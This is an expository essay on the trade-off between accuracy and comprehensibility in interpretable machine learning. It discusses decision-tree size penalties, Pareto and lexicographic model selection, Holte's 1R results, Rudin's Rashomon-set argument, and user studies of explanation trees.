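All of these methods move a model towards what its readers already believe, which helps only as far as those beliefs are true. In the 1980s, many cardiologists prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to patients who had survived a heart attack, because irregular beats were a known sign of danger. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs. If those cardiologists had written their belief into a program as a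 hard constraint, the program could have produced a rule that recommended the drugs, but never one that treated them as a risk.

In the pneumonia model, asthma appeared to protect patients. A constraint that asthma can never lower the predicted risk would have protected patients from this harmful rule, but it would also have kept the developers from noticing the effect of intensive treatment in the records.

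A program can't tell a dangerous artefact from a discovery by accuracy alone. In the dementia data, wrong-way conditions didn't improve the predictions, so there was no reason to keep them. Pazzani and colleagues say they would have tolerated such conditions if accuracy had required them, and that explaining them might have led to new insights. But the asthma pattern did hold in the records, and a model that used it would probably have predicted deaths more accurately in hospitals that kept treating patients the same way. Only someone who asked why the pattern existed could see that it was unsafe to act on.

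A hospital could train one model with constraints and one without, and use the constrained model for patients. It could then give its specialists a list of the conditions that the constraints removed, with the number of patients each was based on. Most would be coincidences, like the healthy patient who doesn't know the date, but a few might be worth investigating.

Ratings of how willing experts are to follow a list of rules don't measure how much they learn from it, because experts rate rules higher when they already agree with them. If a program had simply turned the two neurologists' own opinions into rules, they would probably have rated its list above every list in the study without learning anything about dementia from it.

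## Does comprehensibility cost accuracy?

Pazzani and colleagues made their rule lists more acceptable to two neurologists without making them less accurate. Many researchers nevertheless expect that a model people can understand must predict less well than one they can't. To measure this trade-off, they need a number for comprehensibility, and they usually use the model's size. For example, they limit a tree to a few leaves and count how many more mistakes it makes. This count measures the accuracy lost by making a model comprehensible only if the smaller model is easier for its readers to understand.

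### The price of a leaf

The clinic's penalty per leaf follows a standard formula. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, search for the tree that minimises

error + λ × number of leaves,

where λ (lambda) is the penalty. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) uses the same formula. According to *MurTree* (2020), which counts questions instead of leaves, the idea goes back to the original work on CART in 1984.

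With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce training error by more than one percentage point, which means correcting at least two mistakes in the clinic's 100 records. A question that corrects fewer can stay in the tree only if the questions below it correct enough additional mistakes to outweigh the penalty for all the added leaves.

This is reasonable protection against chance patterns when there are 100 patients, but much less so when there are 10,000, because a leaf then has to correct more than 100 mistakes. Suppose that 80 of the 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and that one question identifies all of them with no false alarms. Such a pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a tree without the question will also do worse on new patients. The algorithm still leaves the question out, because 80 patients are only 0.8% of the records. An analyst can lower λ to get the question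 back, but has to know that something is missing.

The table compares five trees for the clinic. The three-leaf tree is new. It splits patients by oxygen and then by breathing rate. It makes five more mistakes than the four-leaf tree because it doesn't split on age, so it predicts admission for five younger patients whom doctors sent home.

| Leaves | Mistakes per 100 patients | Values of λ at which this tree scores best |
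|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Above 0.16 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.045 to 0.16 |
| 3 | 10 | None |
| 4 | 5 | 0.02 to 0.045 |
| 5 | 3 | Below 0.02 |

The three-leaf tree doesn't score best at any penalty λ. The four-leaf tree scores better than it when λ is below 0.05, and the two-leaf tree scores better than it when λ is above 0.04. Yet a doctor might reasonably want the three-leaf tree, since it makes fewer mistakes than the two-leaf tree and is smaller than the four-leaf one.

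Freitas (2004), in *A Critical Review of Multi-Objective Optimization in Data Mining*, describes this as a general fault of weighted sums. In Freitas's example, a job applicant scores 7 in both machine learning and statistics. One rival scores 9.5 in machine learning and 5 in statistics, and another has the reverse scores. Whatever weights the employer chooses, one of the two rivals wins, although many employers would prefer the applicant who knows both subjects. Freitas also objects that accuracy and size have different units, and that analysts usually set the weights by intuition or trial and error.

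### Choosing without weights

Freitas prefers two other methods. The first is to show the user the Pareto front, which contains every model that no other model beats on one criterion without doing worse on the other. All five of the clinic's trees are on the front, because each extra leaf reduces mistakes. A six-leaf tree with four mistakes would not be, since the five-leaf tree is both smaller and more accurate. The doctors can look at the trees and decide whether two fewer mistakes per 100 patients are worth a fifth leaf.

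The drawback is that the front can be long and can include useless models, such as the single leaf that sends every patient home. Freitas (2024), in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, points out that a program may spend much of its time on models that most users would reject immediately.

The second method is lexicographic ordering, which ranks the criteria by importance. The program compares two trees on accuracy first, and considers size only if the difference in accuracy is within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the clinic's five-leaf tree (97% correct) and four-leaf tree (95%) count as equally accurate, so the program picks the smaller one. It rejects the three-leaf tree (90%) as too inaccurate. Freitas argues that people can easily say that accuracy matters more than size, but would struggle to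 justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

Somebody still has to choose the tolerance, and pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. With a tolerance of five points, the three-leaf tree beats the four-leaf tree and the four-leaf tree beats the five-leaf tree, because each pair ties on accuracy and the smaller tree wins ties. But the five-leaf tree beats the three-leaf tree, because it is seven points more accurate. The clinic can avoid the cycle by comparing every tree with the most accurate one, which again favors the four-leaf tree.

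Freitas proposes combining the two methods, so that users can rank some criteria and leave others open. In both methods, the second criterion can be something other than size. The clinic could record the mistakes nurses make when using each tree and plot them against the tree's own accuracy. The resulting front would show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a more comprehensible tree, at least for nurses and that task.

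### One question against a whole tree

The best-known evidence that small models can be accurate is Holte's *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993). Holte's program, 1R, picks a single feature and predicts the outcome from that alone. Holte compared it with C4.5 on 16 datasets, averaging the results over 25 random splits of each dataset into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on seven of the datasets. The first column of figures gives the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome.

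| Dataset | Most common outcome | One question (1R) | C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 54.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Iris flowers | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Labour contracts | 64.9 | 71.5 | 77.2 |
| Hypothyroidism | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

On average, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4.5. Without the chess and soybean datasets, the gap was 3.1 points. On half of the datasets, 1R was within 2.6 points of C4.5.

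Holte attributes the two failures to the fact that nearly all the features in those datasets have very few possible values. If a feature has two values, a rule based on it can make at most two different predictions, too few to tell four soybean diseases apart. The chess data have only two outcomes, but 35 of their 36 features are yes-or-no facts about the position, and a single such fact rarely decides an endgame.

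A small difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in the number of errors. 1R misclassified 2.8% of hypothyroidism cases and C4.5 misclassified 0.9%, so the simpler rule made about three times as many errors. 1R also misclassified about one mushroom in 60, an error rate far too high for deciding which ones are safe to eat.

The 1R rules are also not always small. The program allows a question to have many answers, and its mushroom rule has nine leaves. Although that rule contains only one question, it has more than twice as many leaves as the clinic's tree.

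Elomaa considered the gap in accuracy significant, and compared the best accuracy that one-question trees could possibly reach with the best that larger trees could reach. The differences were again significant on some datasets, so a better program for choosing the question would not have closed the gap on those. Elomaa also discussed how representative Holte's datasets were, which matters because a collection of easy problems would make simple rules look better than they are.

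Holte also reprints earlier results for four programs that each learned trees from 12 datasets. The programs that built larger trees nearly always made more mistakes. For hypothyroidism, trees with about five leaves were wrong around 1% of the time, and trees with 34 leaves were wrong 7% of the time. But a program that picks poor questions needs more of them, which could explain both the size of its trees and their errors. So comparing different programs can't show what happens when somebody removes leaves from a good tree.

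### When the smallest tree is too small

*Exploring the Decision Forest* (Murphy and Pazzani, 1994) tested the effect of size more directly. Designers of learning algorithms often appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is best. Murphy and Pazzani used a massively parallel computer to build every decision tree that classified a set of training cases without a mistake, then checked how well trees of each size predicted new cases.

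In the main experiment, each case had five yes-or-no features, A, B, X, Y and Z. The right answer was "yes" if A and B were both true, or if X, Y and Z were all true. The experiment used 20 of the 32 possible cases for training and the other 12 for testing. A tree needs at least eight questions to get all 32 right.

Over 100 trials, the smallest trees were not the most accurate. Trees with five questions made fewer mistakes on average than trees with four, and trees with seven made fewer than trees with six. But from seven to 16 questions, the average number of mistakes rose with size.

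A tree can be too small to express the true rule. The rule here needs at least eight questions, so a four-question tree that fits all 20 training cases must be wrong about at least one of the other 12.

Murphy and Pazzani also calculated how often a larger tree would be more accurate. When the smallest tree that fitted the data had six questions, a randomly chosen tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and less accurate 23% of the time. But when the smallest tree had five questions, it was more likely to beat a larger tree than to lose to one. Whether to prefer the smallest tree therefore depended on details that normally aren't available to a learner.

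Murphy and Pazzani repeated the experiment with two real datasets. With the contact lens data, which Allahyari and Lavesson later showed to students, the smallest trees were again not always the most accurate. With data on space shuttle landings, mistakes rose steadily with tree size. Murphy and Pazzani still recommend preferring simpler trees when nothing is known about the problem, because so many complicated trees fit the data and most of them are wrong.

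These were tiny problems in which the features fully determined the answer. In medical records, two patients with the same recorded features can have different outcomes, so pruning is more useful there.

In *Intermediate Decision Trees*, Holder grew trees level by level on 66 datasets, many of them from real applications, and used the test cases to find the best point to stop growing each tree. On 46 datasets, the tree at that point made significantly fewer mistakes than the tree C4.5 produced by pruning, and on five it made significantly more. But when a program had to choose the stopping point from the training data alone, C4.5's pruning did better on most datasets. A tree of another size is often more accurate than the one a program chooses, but the program may not be able to find it from the training data.

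### What a limit of seven costs

Each of Holte's rules used a single question, and few people would insist on models that simple. In 2022, researchers tested a looser limit on 90 datasets, each with two possible outcomes. They allowed decision trees, rule sets and linear models at most seven elements, a number they took from Miller's work on memory. They compared the best of these small models with the best of several complicated ones, including random forests and neural networks.

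The complicated models were more accurate on 62 of the 90 datasets. The difference was small on most datasets, but the complicated models were far better on a few, and the small models were far better on a few others. The gap tended to be larger when the two outcomes were hard to separate with a linear model, and smaller when more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome.

The researchers also regained some of the lost accuracy without making the models larger. They first trained a complicated model, then trained a small one to imitate its predictions instead of learning from the original records. On average, this made the small models slightly more accurate, possibly because the complicated model had filtered out some of the noise in the records.

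This is the broadest evidence here that a strict size limit reduces accuracy, but the study leaves out the sizes that matter most to many designers. The researchers also trained trees and rule sets without a limit, and counted them as complicated if they had more than 50 elements, so a tree with 15 or 30 leaves belonged to neither group. Such a tree might have recovered most of the lost accuracy. Doctors might also have found it as easy to use as one with seven leaves, or more informative, but the study can't show this because nobody had to read the models. The comparison also left out boosted trees, which are often among the most accurate models for tables of data, so the limit may reduce accuracy more than these results suggest.

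### Rudin's argument that simple, accurate models exist

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is probably the best-known critic of the supposed trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand, or that its owner keeps secret. Her claim mainly concerns data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income, where she says simple and complicated models often perform about equally well.

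One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A list of three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted new arrests about as accurately.

The smaller model could do better in practice, because people make mistakes when they fill in long forms. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With two entries, it is 2%. Researchers who test both models on data without such errors would miss this advantage.

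Rudin also argues that people can improve a model's accuracy by reading it. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Engineers who could read the models noticed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more. This benefit came from what the engineers recognised in the model, so a small model full of features they didn't understand would presumably have helped less.

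*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why simple, accurate models should be common. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The models that come close to the best one make up the Rashomon set. For example, the set could contain every tree whose score is at most 15% worse than the best score. With λ = 0.01, the clinic's five-leaf tree has the best score, 0.08, so the limit is 0.092. The four-leaf tree scores 0.09, so it is in the set.

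The argument starts with noise in the data. If two patients with identical records have different outcomes, no model can predict both correctly. With noise like this, complicated models tend to learn chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this will switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

A large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Suppose a complicated model's predicted risk of pneumonia follows a wavy curve with age. If the data are too noisy to distinguish this curve from any other within two percentage points of it, a smooth curve or a few flat steps may stay within that margin. Either would predict about as well and be much easier to describe.

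Rudin states the argument's two conditions. The data must be noisy enough, and the simple models must be flexible enough to come close to the complicated ones. Image and language data usually don't meet the first condition, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and very large neural networks do best on them. Holte's chess data also fit this pattern, since the position fully determines the result and a single question predicted it very badly. But a lack of noise doesn't always make simple models less accurate. The mushroom data contain little or no noise too, and one question was enough for 98% accuracy.

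### Objections to the argument

One objection is that "simple" can mean many things. Rudin means a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Such models include generalized additive models, which draw a separate curve for each feature and add up the results, and trees from algorithms that search for the best whole tree. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because he considered only linear models and the weaker trees that CART produces. She may be right, but a sheet of paper has room for far more than seven elements, so her view is compatible with the finding that a limit of seven usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

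Even if a good small tree exists, it can be hard to find. With only ten yes-or-no features, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees of depth four, according to Hu and colleagues. Their algorithm avoids checking most of them by proving that whole groups of trees can't contain the best one. Rudin says newer programs take seconds or minutes even for large datasets, so this objection is weaker than it was in Breiman's time.

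An interpretable model that is about as accurate as a complex one may still not be accurate enough. If a hospital network sees a million patients a year, a model that is half a percentage point less accurate makes 5,000 more mistakes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, but these are also the decisions in which a small loss of accuracy can do the most harm. A hospital has to compare the additional mistakes with those its staff would catch because they could read the model.

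Recent work on tables of data supports both sides. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complicated neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems. But in January 2025, researchers in Germany published a new version of TabPFN, a neural network for small tables that was more accurate on average than boosted trees in their tests. That average doesn't show how much accuracy a good small tree would lose on a particular noisy dataset, but it is evidence that complicated networks can be useful for tables. On the other side, Rossberg and colleagues lost almost no accuracy in 2026 when they chose features that people understood better, although their random forests were still just as hard to read.

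The existence of many good models is also a weaker reason to prefer small ones than it might seem. If hundreds of trees are about equally accurate, some are probably small, but others are larger and contain findings that a specialist wants to see. The hospital could let the specialist choose from the whole set with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the small trees will make no sense, like the fairly accurate dementia rules that treated wrong answers as signs of health.

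### The rheumatologist's choice

In a rheumatology case that Lavrač describes, the specialist preferred a tree that was both larger and less accurate than the pruned one. This reverses the usual picture of the trade-off, in which the small model is comprehensible and the large one is accurate.

If the researchers had plotted accuracy against size, they would have found no trade-off, because the pruned tree was better on both. A program that displayed only the Pareto front would have left out the specialist's tree. If the researchers had used the specialist's judgement instead of size, both trees would have been on the front, the pruned tree for its accuracy and the specialist's tree for being more informative.

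In this case, giving the specialist what they wanted meant adding branches to the tree, which made it less accurate. A designer who assumed that readers always want smaller trees would have looked for a loss of accuracy from removing branches instead.

Lavrač doesn't report how much accuracy the larger tree lost. If the loss was a fraction of a percentage point, the specialist's choice was reasonable even for diagnosing patients. If it was ten points, the researchers would have done better to use the pruned tree for predictions and show the larger one separately, as a description of the disease.

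### Larger trees that explain the same black box

A common way to avoid the trade-off is to keep an accurate black-box model and explain it with a small decision tree that imitates it. The predictions stay as accurate, but the explanation may be wrong. Rudin points out that a tree that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten. If the two always agreed, the tree could replace the black box.

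Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, tested how the size of a decision tree affects the people who use it. They told 57 psychology students that an AI system could predict almost perfectly which region a wine came from, based on seven measurements such as alcohol and colour intensity. The students had to learn to make the same predictions. Three groups had trees to help them, which were one, two and three questions deep respectively, and a fourth group had no tree.

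Everyone first classified 60 wines and learned after each one whether they were right. They then classified 60 more without this feedback. The groups with a tree also did a final round without the tree.

Students with a tree classified the wines much more accurately than students without one, but the depth of the tree barely affected accuracy. However, students with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long to decide as students with the one-question tree. Accuracy fell once students no longer had the tree, although Zhang and colleagues report that the students kept some of the benefit.

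Students with deeper trees rated their own understanding higher and trusted both the tree and the AI system more, even though the deeper trees took more time and didn't clearly improve accuracy. Students whose trees had only one or two questions trusted the AI system less than students who had no explanation at all.

Part of the difference in ratings may come from the questions. The score for understanding was the average of seven answers, including ratings of how complete and how detailed the tree's explanation was. A three-level tree is more detailed than a one-level tree, so students could rate it higher without understanding the system any better. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that students who had worked hard with a deep tree may have wanted to believe it was worth the effort.

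The wine task was probably too easy to show whether the extra questions helped. Zhang and colleagues had removed a third type of wine and six of the original 13 measurements after a pilot, and they think the students with trees were already almost as accurate as they could be. With a harder task, a one-question tree would misrepresent the AI system more often, and people who relied on it should make more mistakes. The deepest tree had at most eight leaves, so the experiment also doesn't show when a larger explanation would start to confuse people.
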